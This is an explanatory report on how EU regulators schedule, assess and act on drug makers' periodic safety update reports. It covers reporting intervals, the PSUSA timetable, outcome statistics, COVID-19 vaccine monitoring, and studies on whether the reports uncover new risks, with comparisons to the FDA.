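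EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), a guide for assessors issued in April, explains that under this approach a new active substance generally starts with six-monthly reports. A known substance in a new form or combination can often keep its existing, longer interval.

For a mature drug, an open safety question does not by itself justify frequent reports. The assessor should consider how serious the concern is, how many people take the drug, and whether a short cycle would produce enough new information to lead to action. Once the company has characterised the risk, the interval between reports should generally lengthen again. An ongoing safety study is not a reason to keep the cycle short, since the company can submit its results separately.

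EMA regards low use of a drug as a reason to lengthen the interval between reports, so that each one contains meaningful data, provided that use is not about to grow much. Suppose 400 people are taking a drug at any one time, and a reaction affects 1 in 1,000 users a year. Even if doctors report every case, the company can expect only 0.2 cases in six months and 1.2 in three years. The chance that a report contains at least one new case is about 18 per cent if it covers six months and 70 per cent if it covers three years.

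This is in tension with EMA's other advice to assessors, which says that uncertainty should be a key driver of their decisions and that it normally falls as more people take a drug. By that standard, rarely used drugs remain uncertain for longest, and many of them are orphan medicines that typically reached the market after tests in a few hundred people. The argument for a long interval is that more frequent reports would not add any patients, so the cumulative data after three years would be the same whether the company had written one report or six. The drawback is that a pattern in the few cases that do arrive may be noticed late, so the approach depends on someone examining individual cases as they come in. EMA accepts that a single well-documented case can be enough for regulators to act.

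PRAC has no such discretion over conditional marketing authorisations. These let a company sell a medicine for an unmet medical need before it has complete clinical data, on condition that it supplies the rest later. A separate EU regulation, No 507/2006, sets their reporting interval at six months. The missing data are a good reason for close attention, but the rule also covers a conditional medicine with 400 users, for which EMA's own reasoning would often support a longer interval.

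### Monthly reports on COVID-19 vaccines

During mass vaccination, however, six months is too long to wait for a review. When millions of people receive a new product within weeks, even a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000 can produce dozens of cases in a month. EMA therefore required makers of COVID-19 vaccines to submit *summary safety reports* every month for at least six months after authorisation, in addition to the ordinary periodic reports. It reduced the frequency as evidence accumulated.

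By the end of 2022, regulators had assessed 56 of these reports on six vaccines, according to EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks*, which covers 2019 to 2022. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines had 13 each, and Janssen's had 10. After assessing a monthly report, regulators could ask for a review of all the evidence on a problem by the following month, change the product information directly, leave a question for the next full report, or open a separate signal procedure. They opened a signal procedure to examine capillary leak syndrome, a dangerous leakage of fluid from small blood vessels, after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

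The Janssen vaccine is EMA's main example of how the monthly reports helped. In the clinical trials, slightly more people in the vaccine group than in the comparison group had venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins). Most of those affected had other conditions that could have contributed, such as obesity or diabetes, so the trials did not settle whether the vaccine caused the clots. Regulators listed the clots as an important potential risk in the vaccine's first risk management plan and tracked them after authorisation through the monthly reports, which included new cases from ordinary use.

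In September 2021, PRAC concluded that there was a reasonable possibility that the vaccine caused the clots. EMA added them to the product information as a rare side effect, with a warning for people at higher risk, and health professionals received a letter. The EU had authorised the vaccine in March, so a first ordinary report, with a lock point six months after that and 70 days for writing, would not have been due until November.

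The trials had already raised the suspicion of this risk, and the monthly reports helped to resolve it. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of other monitoring, because regulators were also searching EudraVigilance at least weekly and comparing the number of cases with the number expected without vaccination. EMA learned of a different and more dangerous reaction to the same vaccine, in which clots occur together with a low platelet count, from a case in the United States before anyone in the EU had received the vaccine.

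EMA's 2026 guidance keeps the method for future campaigns. It recommends a short reporting cycle for vaccines that many people will receive quickly. Regulators may supplement this cycle with summary reports every one to two months.

### A formula for old drugs

At the other extreme, regulators gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries on the EU's 2012 reference date list a reporting interval of 13 years, with a lock point in 2025. Most of these entries were for substances that had been in use for decades and had no safety issue that called for frequent review. By February 2022, 1,188 of these deferred entries remained, and their reports were all due at about the same time.

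PRAC asked for a statistical tool to spread them out. Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*, describe how a team made up mostly of EMA staff built it. They first asked national regulators which of 17 variables mattered for setting an interval, and 24 people from 16 authorities replied. The same panel then proposed intervals for 45 substances. The team fitted a regression to those answers, using five inputs:

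$$\ln(1+T)=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(1+A)+\beta_2\ln(1+S)+\beta_3\ln(1+R)+\beta_4\ln(1+C)+\beta_5\ln(1+P)$$

Here $T$ is the interval in years and $A$ is the number of years since the substance's first approval. $S$ is the number of signals in the past three years that led to regulatory action, and $R$ is the number of formal EU safety reviews, known as referrals. $C$ is the number of case reports in EudraVigilance over the past three years, and $P$ is the number of those that involved exposure during pregnancy. Adding 1 to each quantity avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

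The model explained up to 70 per cent of the variation in the panel's answers, and the substance's age accounted for most of that. A single signal that led to action shortened the predicted interval by about five months. Only age and signals had statistically significant effects, which is unsurprising with only 45 substances. EMA's guidance gives weight to exposure, but the formula leaves it out because estimates existed for only a few substances. The number of case reports is at best a rough substitute for exposure, since it also depends on how dangerous the drug is and how diligently doctors report.

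To test the model, the team applied it to another 118 entries and showed the results to the national regulators. All 16 who responded accepted the proposed interval for 79 entries, and at least 14 accepted it for each of the other 39. This is a fairly weak test, because the reviewers came from the same group whose opinions had trained the model, and they saw its answer before giving their own. The test shows that the model can propose intervals that regulators consider reasonable, but nobody checked whether reporting at those intervals would have caught past safety problems in time.

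The team then ran the tool on 1,132 deferred entries, leaving out some that it could not match to EMA's product database. The tool proposed an interval of nine to ten years for 77 per cent of them. The share of all entries on the list with an interval of seven years or more rose from 17 to 46 per cent.

Regulators also had to find time for the extra assessments. Without the deferred entries, they expected to assess a median of 868 substances a year between 2022 and 2032. If they kept to that number, some deferred substances would still be unreviewed in 2100. With a limit of 955 a year, they would finish in 2059. With 1,000 a year, an increase of 15 per cent, they could review every entry by 2038, although the total would reach about 1,100 in some years as substances already reviewed came due again.

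PRAC endorsed the new intervals in November 2022, and EMA is phasing them in under the 1,000-a-year plan. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues expect little effect on patients, because the rest of the EU's safety monitoring continues between reports. They also call the figure of 1,000 arbitrary. The date of an old drug's next report therefore depends partly on how many assessments regulators can manage, and for some substances it could come as late as 26 years after the list began.

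## What does the regulator do with a drug report?

EU regulators read a periodic report to find out whether the drug has new risks and whether its known risks or its balance of benefit and risk have changed. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), they must then decide whether to change the drug's authorisation. For a substance approved in more than one EU country, they normally do all this through the single assessment (PSUSA).

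One country's medicines authority does the detailed assessment on behalf of the others. Some medicines have one EU-wide authorisation from the European Commission, and others have separate national ones. If the assessment includes at least one EU-wide product, PRAC appoints the lead assessor. If all the products are national, a coordination group of the national authorities appoints a lead country.

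PRAC's members include representatives of patients and health professionals, who have full voting rights. EMA screens committee members and outside experts for ties to industry, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). When a PRAC member announced in 2025 that they planned to join a drug company, EMA immediately barred them from all the agency's work. Such rules matter because EMA depends on industry for money. In 2025, 91 per cent of its income came from evaluating medicines and related work, largely in company fees.

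### From submission to decision

EMA first checks that the report's files are technically in order, but nobody validates the content before the assessment begins. The assessment then follows a timetable that EMA publishes:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessment starts |
| 60 | The lead assessor issues a preliminary report |
| 90 | The company has answered questions, and PRAC members or national authorities have commented |
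| 105 | The lead assessor updates the report, if necessary |
| 120 | PRAC adopts a recommendation |
| 134 | A second body adopts its position, if PRAC has recommended a change |
| 201 | The European Commission issues a decision, if the case needs one |

The directive sets the same limits of 60, 30 and 15 days for the first three stages. It then requires PRAC to adopt the assessment at its next meeting and gives the second body 30 days, which is longer than EMA's timetable allows.

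The maker of the invented arthritis drug from earlier had received 12 reports of liver failure. In the preliminary report, the lead assessor might accept that the drug can cause liver failure but ask for a breakdown of the cases by age and dose, to judge whether the proposed warning is adequate. The company has 30 days to answer and cannot extend the deadline. It can also dispute the wording of the warning or suggest its own.

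The lead assessor then has only 15 days to deal with the answers. EMA's guidance for assessors therefore limits questions to those that could lead to regulatory action or affect the balance of benefit and risk, and rules out any that are "merely nice to have". If the company still strongly disagrees with the updated report, it has two working days to object and can ask to argue its case in person before PRAC.

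If PRAC recommends no change, the procedure ends. If it recommends a change, the recommendation goes to the CHMP, EMA's main committee on human medicines, when an EU-wide product is involved, and to the coordination group when all the products are national. Either body can differ from PRAC's advice but must then explain its scientific grounds in detail.

The Commission makes the final, binding decision in every case that includes an EU-wide product. When only national products are involved, the coordination group's position is binding if all its members agree. If they don't, the Commission decides.

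If an assessment leaves an important question open and the next report is more than a year away, regulators can ask for the data sooner. The maker of an EU-wide product then typically has two to six months to supply it. For national products, regulators can use a separate follow-up procedure, but only in exceptional cases, as *PSURs (Periodic safety update reports)* from AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, explains.

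The steps above are those of the existing medicines law, which the EU has just reformed. The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). A transition period will run until 2028 while member states update their national laws, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

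### Four possible outcomes

Regulators can do one of four things with the authorisation after the assessment:

- **Maintain it.** The terms stay as they are.
- **Vary it.** Regulators change the terms, for example by adding a warning, lowering the recommended dose or removing an approved use. They can also drop a safety measure that has become routine medical practice.
- **Suspend it.** The company must stop selling the drug for the time being. It must keep submitting periodic reports, because regulators could lift the suspension.
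- **Revoke it.** The authorisation ends.

Between 2019 and 2022, PRAC issued 3,373 recommendations after assessing periodic reports, according to EMA. It maintained the authorisation in 2,753 cases and recommended a variation in the other 620, or 18 per cent. No assessment led to a suspension or a revocation.

Periodic reports can also contribute to stronger action. When an assessor finds a problem too serious or too complicated for a 120-day review, regulators can move it to a referral. EMA completed 17 safety referrals in the same four years. Thirteen led to variations. In the other four, PRAC concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits, and those medicines have since left the market.

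One such referral concerned Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Its periodic report included heart attacks soon after infusions and immune diseases of the liver and nervous system, and some patients had died. The assessors had too little information about individual cases to evaluate them properly, so the Commission opened the referral in April 2019. Regulators restricted the drug during the review. They later kept those restrictions and also excluded patients with certain heart, circulation or bleeding disorders.

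PRAC assessed 273 signals over the same period, and 142 of them led directly to new product information. Periodic reports therefore led to about four times as many changes as signals did, but from twelve times as many assessments. The lower rate is unsurprising, because PRAC takes up a signal after someone has judged it worth checking, whereas a periodic report arrives on schedule whether or not anything has happened. The figures don't show whether the reports revealed the risks behind these changes or only confirmed what regulators already knew.

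In 2025 EMA and the national authorities finished 906 assessments of periodic reports, compared with 913 in 2024 and 846 in 2023. Of these, 604 covered only EU-wide products, 257 only national ones and 45 both. PRAC had about 75 periodic assessments to conclude in an average month, along with signals (it assessed 60 that year), risk management plans and safety studies, so it can't have debated many of the periodic assessments at length. National authorities also receive reports on drugs approved in only one country, more than 2,800 between 2019 and 2022.

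### How long a new harm can wait

Suppose a company that reports every six months learns of a new harm on the first day of a reporting interval, and nobody reports it through any other channel. The company waits about 183 days for the data lock point and can take another 70 to submit the report, on day 253. PRAC makes its recommendation 120 days into the assessment, on day 373, and the Commission may not decide until day 454, almost 15 months after the company learned of the harm.

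The wait is much longer for drugs with longer reporting intervals:

| Reporting interval | Report due | PRAC recommendation | Commission decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Day 253 | Day 373 | Day 454 |
| One year | Day 435 | Day 555 | Day 636 |
| Three years | Day 1,186 | Day 1,306 | Day 1,387 |

With a three-year interval, the decision could come 3.8 years after the first case. These figures are slightly too low because each assessment starts on a fixed date after the submission deadline. They also depend on the first report containing enough evidence for regulators to act on.

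The urgent channels exist because no regulator could accept such delays for a dangerous reaction. Companies must send each serious suspected reaction to EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning of it. If regulators start an urgent EU procedure, PRAC discusses the problem at its next meeting, as EMA explains.

Regulators can act quickly outside the periodic cycle, as they did with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. On 7 March 2021, Austria alerted the other EU countries to unusual blood clots after vaccination, including one death. People in the European Economic Area had already received more than 3 million doses. EMA opened an accelerated signal procedure within days. By 24 March, 17 days after the alert, the product information had a new warning and health professionals had received a letter. On 7 April, PRAC recommended listing clots with low platelets as a side effect, and the change took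 effect two days later.

The accelerated review required extra PRAC meetings, a panel of outside experts and help from regulators around the world. Regulators could not do this for every suspicion about a drug, so less urgent questions wait for the periodic report.

### How much the assessors check

The lead assessor works mainly from what the company sends. EMA expects assessors to know how doctors use the drug and what scientists are debating about it, but does not expect them to routinely search the literature or EudraVigilance. An assessor who knows of an important study that the company left out can ask the company to discuss it.

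Assessors also don't have to compare the company's case counts with those in EudraVigilance. The two databases can have different contents and cut-off dates, so a mismatch proves little. If numbers in a report's text differ slightly from those in its tables, the assessor can note this but generally shouldn't question the company about it. Assessors shouldn't look for new signals in the summary tables, which contain too little detail to show whether the drug caused an event.

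Assessors have good reasons not to repeat every company's searches. The company has the fullest data and a legal duty to analyse it, and regulators search EudraVigilance separately. Repeating the searches for 900 assessments a year would also leave assessors little time to judge the results. But relying on the company's searches gives weak protection against omissions. An assessor can see the list of search terms and object if a company searches for liver failure under too few of them, but will probably notice that an unfavourable study has been left out only if they already know about it.

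The prospect of an inspection gives companies a reason to be careful. An assessor with serious doubts about the data can record them as a compliance problem for the company to fix in its next report. The assessor can also alert the company's supervisory authority. This may lead to a new inspection, or the problem may be added to one already planned. Inspectors can check the integrity of the company's safety database, which a reader of the report cannot do.

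According to EMA, when PRAC finds a drug's balance of benefit and risk unchanged, it means only that new information from the period the report covers did not change the positive balance assumed at the start, not that PRAC has endorsed every approved use. Some old drugs have approved uses that rest on trials too weak to win approval today. EMA tells assessors not to question those uses on that ground alone, without relevant new data in the report.

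The assessment also works poorly for harms that take years to appear. Cancer, heart attacks and dementia are common and have many causes, so individual case reports rarely show whether a drug contributed. EMA advises assessors to rely on studies that compare users of the drug with other patients. The company may have such studies under way, but sometimes regulators need to find the data themselves.

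### Aflibercept and blocked retinal arteries

Doctors inject the drug aflibercept into the eye, mainly to treat wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. While assessing its periodic report, regulators became concerned that the drug might increase the risk of central retinal artery occlusion, a blockage of the main artery supplying the retina.

To interpret the cases, regulators needed a background rate for people with this eye disease. EMA studied electronic health records from the United Kingdom, France and Germany and found roughly 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 patient-years, similar to the rate expected in the general population. PRAC considered this result, the literature and the cases in EudraVigilance, and decided the label did not need to change.

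The study could not rule out a small effect of the drug, since the top of the estimated range is twice the bottom. The rate also covers everyone with the disease, including the many who receive injections of aflibercept or similar drugs, so it isn't the rate for untreated patients alone. Still, if injections had greatly increased the risk, the rate for the whole group should have been noticeably higher than the general population's.

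Such studies are rare compared with the number of reports. Between 2019 and 2022, EMA started 28 database studies to support PRAC's work. Even if all of them had concerned periodic reports, they would have covered fewer than one assessment in a hundred. EMA has since gained access to far more data through DARWIN EU, a network of organisations that hold health records. By the end of 2025, the network had 33 data partners and covered more than 180 million people in 16 European countries.

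### What becomes public

The company's report goes into an electronic repository open to national authorities and EMA's committees. The public can see the outcomes of assessments, but not all in one place. EMA publishes outcomes for EU-wide products on each medicine's page, and those for purely national products in a separate set of downloads. When an assessment covers both kinds of product, changes to the national products appear in a Commission register. Committee minutes also contain outcomes and summaries of the discussion.

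Competing companies see much more than the public does. When several companies sell the same substance, each receives the full assessment report, including data from its rivals' reports. EMA does not redact it first, because it does not regard safety data in the standard format as commercially confidential. The companies may use the data only for the assessment. To protect patients, EMA asks companies to include details of individual cases only when they are necessary for the analysis.

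### From the decision to the leaflet

For an EU-wide product, the Commission's decision changes the product information directly. National products take longer, because each company must apply to each country's authority for the change. If the coordination group agreed unanimously, the company has 105 days from the group's position to apply, made up of 45 days for translations and another 60 for the application. Generic manufacturers that took no part in the assessment must update their labels too.

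PRAC recommends one wording for all the products, but it cannot see every national label, and the new text may not fit neatly into all of them. National authorities settle the details with the companies.

Companies often fail to make the changes in full. *Implementation of PRAC Periodic Safety Update Report Single Assessment (PSUSA)* (Šarinić and Amiri, 2021) reviewed 87 assessments of nationally approved cancer drugs that EMA had published between July 2012 and December 2020. Where the outcome was a variation, it examined the product information in ten EU countries. Companies had fully implemented about 63 per cent of the recommendations in western and northern Europe, 48 per cent in central Europe, 45 per cent in eastern Europe and 43 per cent in southern Europe. Large and small countries differed little.

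Full implementation took an average of 9.3 months for the information doctors use and 9.4 months for patient leaflets, which is longer than the whole assessment, including the Commission's decision. These averages can include only labels that were changed.

The study covers only one class of drugs and counts a label as incomplete even if it has most of the recommended text. Šarinić and Amiri did not measure whether the gaps harmed patients, and they call for research on this. The finding is still troubling, because a new warning cannot protect anyone until it reaches doctors and patients. The next periodic assessment may miss the gaps, because EMA does not expect assessors to look for companies that have ignored earlier decisions. An assessor who finds such a company can report it, and should do so at once if the failure is significant.

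### What FDA does with the reports

The United States has no equivalent of the EU single assessment. FDA staff review periodic reports alongside individual cases in the agency's own database. The federal rule on these reports sets deadlines for companies but none for FDA's review, and no committee has to vote on each report.

If FDA finds new safety information that belongs on a drug's label, a 2007 law allows it to notify the company. The company then has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should not change, and FDA can order the change if they don't agree. FDA also publishes a quarterly list of drugs with potential safety signals from its case database, but it does not routinely publish its assessments of companies' periodic reports.

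## Do drug reports find new risks, or are they mostly paperwork?

Regulators often add a warning to a drug's label after they assess a periodic report, but it is harder to tell how many of those warnings would have appeared just as soon through the faster channels. The evidence suggests that the reports uncover fewer risks than the number of warnings implies. Much of their value probably comes from the review a company must do to write one.

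### Seventy reports on biological medicines

Ebbers and colleagues read confidential periodic reports, and the regulators' assessments of them, at the Dutch medicines authority. They took the first report that arrived between July 2008 and June 2010 for each of 70 biological medicines with EU-wide approval. Biological medicines, such as insulins and antibodies, are made with biotechnology. The median time since approval was 6.9 years.

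The assessment led to a change in the product information in 26 of the 70 cases (37 per cent). In 58 cases (83 per cent), it left at least one suspected risk for the company to review or monitor, and in 23 cases at least one of those risks was newly suspected. Only five assessments led to no follow-up. Regulators had already suspended two of the products. For the other 68, they concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

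Approved drugs rarely lose their favourable balance, so these unchanged verdicts don't show that the assessors were lax. *Comprehensive evaluation of post-approval regulatory actions during the drug lifecycle* (2021) followed 40 new drugs that the EU had approved in 2009 and 2010. Over about ten years, regulators suspended or revoked none of them, and only one, the heart-rhythm drug dronedarone, went through a safety referral. In 68 reports, even careful assessors should expect to find few drugs, if any, whose overall balance has become unfavourable.

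Label changes were much less common for the oldest products:

| Time since first approval | Reports | Reports that led to a label change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 5 to 10 years | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| More than 10 years | 20 | 3 (15%) |

Regulators changed the label after 46 per cent of reports on products up to ten years old. The difference between older and younger products is statistically significant, but with only 20 reports on older products, their true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. The rate also varied by type of drug, with label changes after 15 of 26 reports on drugs for cancer and immune disorders, compared with 11 of 44 reports on everything else. This may explain some of the apparent effect of age, since hormones such as insulin have been used for a long time and act in ways that doctors know well.

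Reports that covered six months or less led to a label change about as often (8 of 26) as those that covered more than a year (7 of 20). However, companies write the more frequent reports mainly about new drugs, about which there is more to learn.

For 45 products, Ebbers and colleagues could also compare one report with the next. Assessors of the first report raised 106 new suspicions. They asked for a review of all the data on 69 and close monitoring of the other 37. By the next report, 7 of the 106 had led to a label change, 31 needed no further action, and 55 had led to another request. The researchers found no further mention of 11, and their published counts leave two unexplained. The 7 per cent that led to a label change is a minimum, because about half of the suspicions were still open when the comparison ended.

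Label changes often came directly from an assessment, but seldom from a suspected risk that an assessor had asked the company to follow up. Ebbers and colleagues did not record whether the company or the assessor proposed each change, which makes the reports' value harder to judge. If companies proposed most of the 26 changes, they may have used the reports as a convenient place for requests they would otherwise have made separately. If assessors proposed most of them, the assessments found problems that companies had missed or been slow to act on.

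The 37 per cent figure also applies only to these products. Across all kinds of EU medicines, 18 per cent of assessments between 2019 and 2022 led to a change.

### Would someone have found the risk anyway?

Other studies have started from known risks and traced how they were first detected. In an earlier study of biological medicines, Ebbers and his co-authors found that assessments of periodic reports had contributed to 38 per cent of regulatory actions after approval. They also cite a study led by Yolanda Alvarez at EMA, in which 64 per cent of a selection of safety signals were first detected through periodic reports.

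These figures show that the reports were involved, but not what would have happened without the reports. In the invented arthritis example, each of the seven new cases of liver failure reaches EudraVigilance within 15 days. Months later, the company discusses them in its periodic report, and PRAC recommends a warning. A researcher who traces the warning back will credit the report, but the regulators already had the cases and might have noticed the pattern and acted sooner without it.

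Counts can also understate the reports' value. If the company notices the same pattern while drafting its report and alerts regulators at once, the warning is credited to the urgent notification. But nobody at the company would have looked at all the cases together if the report had not been due.

The main part of Alvarez's study gives some idea of what another channel could have found. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes how the team applied a statistical screen to past case reports on 191 substances, using data from September 2003 to March 2007. The screen uses the *proportional reporting ratio*. If $a$ of a drug's $n$ case reports mention a particular reaction, and $c$ of the $m$ reports on all other drugs mention it, the ratio is

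$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/n}{c/m}.$$

The screen flags the reaction if there are at least three reports of it and the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. Suppose the database had held 300 case reports on the arthritis drug when the company knew of only five cases of liver failure, and that liver failure appeared in 0.5 per cent of reports on other drugs. The ratio would have been 3.3, with a lower limit of about 1.4, so the screen would have flagged liver failure before any of the seven new cases arrived.

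During the study period, regulators and companies added 405 medically important reactions to the product information of these drugs. The screen would have flagged 217 of them an average of 2.45 years earlier than the existing methods did. It would have flagged 79 later and 109 not at all. The extra work would have been evaluating about seven flags for every reaction caught early.

So periodic reports may have been the first source of so many signals partly because nobody was yet searching the database systematically. Regulators now screen EudraVigilance routinely, and companies have had access to its data since November 2017, according to EMA. The 64 per cent figure probably overstates how often a periodic report would be the first source today.

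But flagging a risk early does not always lead to an earlier decision. When the arthritis company had only five cases of liver failure, it evaluated them and refuted the signal, and it might have done the same if a computer had raised it. The 2.45 years are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the average time saved on those reactions. The screen also did no better than existing methods for 188 of the 405 reactions, and EMA concluded that it should supplement those methods, not replace them.

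Later research on EU label changes covers the other channels but does not isolate periodic reports. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers 172 signals that PRAC assessed between September 2012 and May 2016, of which 101 led to a label change. Case reports were part of the evidence for 87 per cent of the signals, and the only evidence for 43 per cent of those that led to a label change. Regulators can get case reports from a database without waiting for a periodic report.

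New trials also provide information about risks. The researchers who followed 40 drugs for a decade counted 361 updates to sections of their labels, three-quarters of them unfavourable, such as a new side effect or warning. In 27 regulatory procedures, data that a company submitted to support a new use or dose also led to changes in the risk information on the label. Some of these changes were favourable. When golimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, gained a new use, the trial data showed that several known side effects were less frequent than listed on the label.

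Ebbers and colleagues note that a firmer answer is hard to get because periodic reports are compulsory for every product in their study, so there is no group of similar drugs without them. EU regulators could create a comparison by taking old substances for which they consider two reporting intervals equally acceptable and randomly assigning each substance to one of the two. They could then compare how soon new risks reached the labels in each group. Patients would face little extra risk because the rest of the EU's safety monitoring would continue in both groups, but with intervals of several years, the results would take a long time.

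### The scheduled review that Congress abolished

The closest thing to such a test comes from the United States, where a 2007 law required FDA to analyse the case reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. FDA staff did this in addition to their routine monitoring, which made it possible to see what the scheduled review added.

FDA had already tried scheduled reviews in a pilot on five new drugs. The reviews led to label changes but took a lot of staff time, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA's Post-Market NME Safety Reviews "Useful," But May Not Continue* (2009). Reviews in the larger programme rarely led to label changes. Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses*, looked at 458 newly approved products, 300 of which had gone through a scheduled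 analysis. The analysis found a new signal that led to a label change for 11 of the 300. These accounted for fewer than 2 per cent of the 713 safety-related label changes in the study.

FDA therefore carried out about 27 analyses for each label change. *Assessing the impact of pharmacovigilance* (Dal Pan, 2016) reports that, of the analyses that led to no label change, 251 found no new signal and another 38 found one but led to no regulatory action. Dal Pan ran the FDA office responsible for drug safety surveillance at the time.

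Congress dropped the requirement for scheduled analyses in the 21st Century Cures Act and told FDA to publish its best practices for safety monitoring instead. There, FDA (2024) calls the analyses "largely redundant" and an inefficient use of its resources, and says the requirement never applied to many drugs for rare diseases because they never reached 10,000 users. FDA still does one kind of scheduled review. Eighteen months after a label changes because of studies in children, its staff analyse all the reports of harm in children and present the results to a committee of outside experts.

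This evidence counts against periodic review, particularly because the analyses took place early in each drug's life, when there should have been most to find. But FDA both carried out the study and had to do the analyses, so it had a reason to want the requirement gone. More importantly, its staff were going back over case reports that they already monitored. A company's periodic report also covers its unpublished trials, estimates of how many people took the drug, and action by regulators in other countries. The American result shows that a second look at the same database adds little, but it is much weaker evidence about a review that brings in information the regulator does not have.

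### The case that they are paperwork

The 70 reports that Ebbers and colleagues read had a median length of 396 pages, or 69 without the appendices, which listed individual cases. The assessments had a median of 17 pages. Their brevity may reflect good editing, but some of the reports were too long for anyone to read closely. The longest had 30,901 pages, which would take one person more than 1,000 hours to read at two minutes a page, or about half a working year.

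Even the 69 pages are far more than the narrative of about ten pages that CIOMS wanted in 1992. Regulators were partly responsible for the growth. In its comments on the draft of the current format, BIO (2012), the American trade association for biotechnology companies, wrote that some reports were approaching 11,000 pages and that regulators kept asking for more information. It called the reports "very resource intensive". Neither BIO nor Ebbers and colleagues gave a figure for the money or staff hours involved, so page count has to serve as a rough substitute.

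The main remedy was to remove the lists of cases, which regulators can now find in EudraVigilance. EMA advises companies not to include these lists routinely, and assessors not to ask for them, unless they are essential to analysing a particular concern. It also advises assessors to consider whether a review of all the data on a question is likely to reveal anything that could change the label before they request one. Such a review may not be justified for an established drug if the only data are case reports. EMA still had to give this advice in 2026, which suggests that the old practices have not entirely disappeared.

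BIO doubted that the new format's reusable sections would save much work. It said the structure was largely the same as before and asked what was new in it that would save effort. It said that matching the dates of the periodic report and the annual report on drugs under study could make the work harder, because the same people usually write both and would have to do so at the same time. BIO also wanted to keep the bridging reports that ICH was about to abolish, arguing that without them a company would have to write several full reports for countries with different reporting periods.

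Some duplication is still deliberate. In the EU, a company that finishes a required safety study must attach the final study report to its next periodic report. The assessors of the periodic report do not assess the study, which is reviewed in a separate procedure. EMA says the aim is to keep the relevant information together, but accepts that it might revisit the requirement.

BIO had more success with a smaller complaint. The draft asked companies to describe how they looked for signals, which BIO considered an internal matter. EMA now tells companies they don't have to describe routine signal detection in the periodic report, since they must document it elsewhere. This shortens the report, but an assessor who wonders why a signal appeared so late will learn less from it about how the company searched.

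Some of the volume came from concerns that assessors never closed. In 55 of the 70 assessments, regulators told the company to keep monitoring a problem from an earlier report. The number of problems under close watch reached 34 in one case. Ebbers and colleagues found that assessors seldom declared a suspicion settled. It is hard to prove that a drug does not cause a particular harm, and an assessor who keeps a concern on the list takes less risk than one who removes it. The researchers feared that reports would keep growing even without a real safety problem.

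EMA's current guidance is meant to correct this by requiring assessors to justify their requests. If PRAC wants a company to monitor a topic that is not a signal, it must give reasons. Once the company has looked and found nothing, it can propose to stop monitoring. An assessor who disagrees must give scientific reasons.

Another complaint was that reports on old drugs found little. The EU has largely addressed this by exempting generics and setting longer reporting intervals for old substances. Ebbers and colleagues' results support these changes, although even among products more than ten years old, about one report in seven led to a label change.

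Long intervals between reports are harder to defend if they assume that old drugs have no undiscovered risks. Of the 101 label changes that Insani and colleagues studied, 54 concerned drugs more than 15 years old. Signals about these drugs led to a label change 59 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the whole sample. PRAC was still learning about new risks in old drugs, but the study covered signals that it had taken up individually, not the results of periodic reviews. Regulators can therefore wait longer for the periodic report on an old drug only if they keep looking for signals between reports.

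The hardest objection to answer is that the company writes the report. It decides which signals to discuss in depth, how to present them and what conclusion to propose, and it earns money from the drug. In 46 of the 70 cases, assessors asked for missing information, a different presentation of the data or corrections to quality problems. Some reports lacked an estimate of how many patients had taken the drug or left out the results of a safety study. Ebbers and colleagues take these requests as a sign that the assessment procedure keeps the evaluation thorough. The requests also show how often companies sent regulators reports that were incomplete or hard to use. The study does not indicate whether the gaps tended to favour the drug.

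Regulators can limit the company's control over the evidence by using sources it does not own. The July 2025 amendment to the EU rules requires companies to monitor EudraVigilance and use its data together with their own, and EMA expects to see the results in the periodic report. An assessor can then ask about cases that came from other companies or directly from doctors. Regulators would not necessarily do better if they did all the work themselves. FDA's staff had no commercial interest and wrote the scheduled analyses themselves, but still found little, partly because they worked only from reports they already had. The company has to take part because it holds the trial data, sales figures and correspondence with other regulators.

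### What a count of label changes misses

All these studies measure success mainly by changes to a drug's label, which can overstate the benefit to patients. Dal Pan gives the example of cisapride, a stomach drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain medicines. In June 1998, the FDA put its strongest type of warning on the label, and the company wrote to doctors. Researchers compared prescribing at three sites in the year before and the year after. Doctors had often prescribed cisapride to patients who should not have had it, and the warning made no difference to how often they did so.

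Patients may not understand the information either. FDA requires leaflets called Medication Guides for some drugs with serious risks, and companies survey patients to see whether they understand the main risk. FDA staff reviewed 66 of these surveys and found only 20 in which at least 80 per cent of patients correctly answered the questions about that risk. A periodic report can therefore lead to a well-founded warning that prevents no harm.

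In other ways, the count understates what the reports do. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, argues that they should summarise signals rather than detect them. Companies have an interest in this view, since a summary takes less work than a search, but ICH also says that the report's main purpose is to reassess the whole record. By that standard, a report that confirms what everyone believed may have served its purpose. So has one that refutes a suspicion, because doctors can then keep using the drug without an unnecessary warning. Ebbers and colleagues followed 106 suspicions, of which 31 needed no further action and would count as failures if label changes were the only measure.

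Combining different kinds of evidence also seems to help identify real risks. In Insani and colleagues' sample, 20 signals had support from at least three types of source, such as case reports, clinical trials and laboratory studies. PRAC changed the label for 18 of them, compared with 83 of the other 152. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a label change were about eight times as high for signals with several types of support, but because there were only 20 such signals, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 40. Real risks probably show up in more types of evidence, and someone has to check them all to see the pattern. Companies must do this for each periodic report, on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

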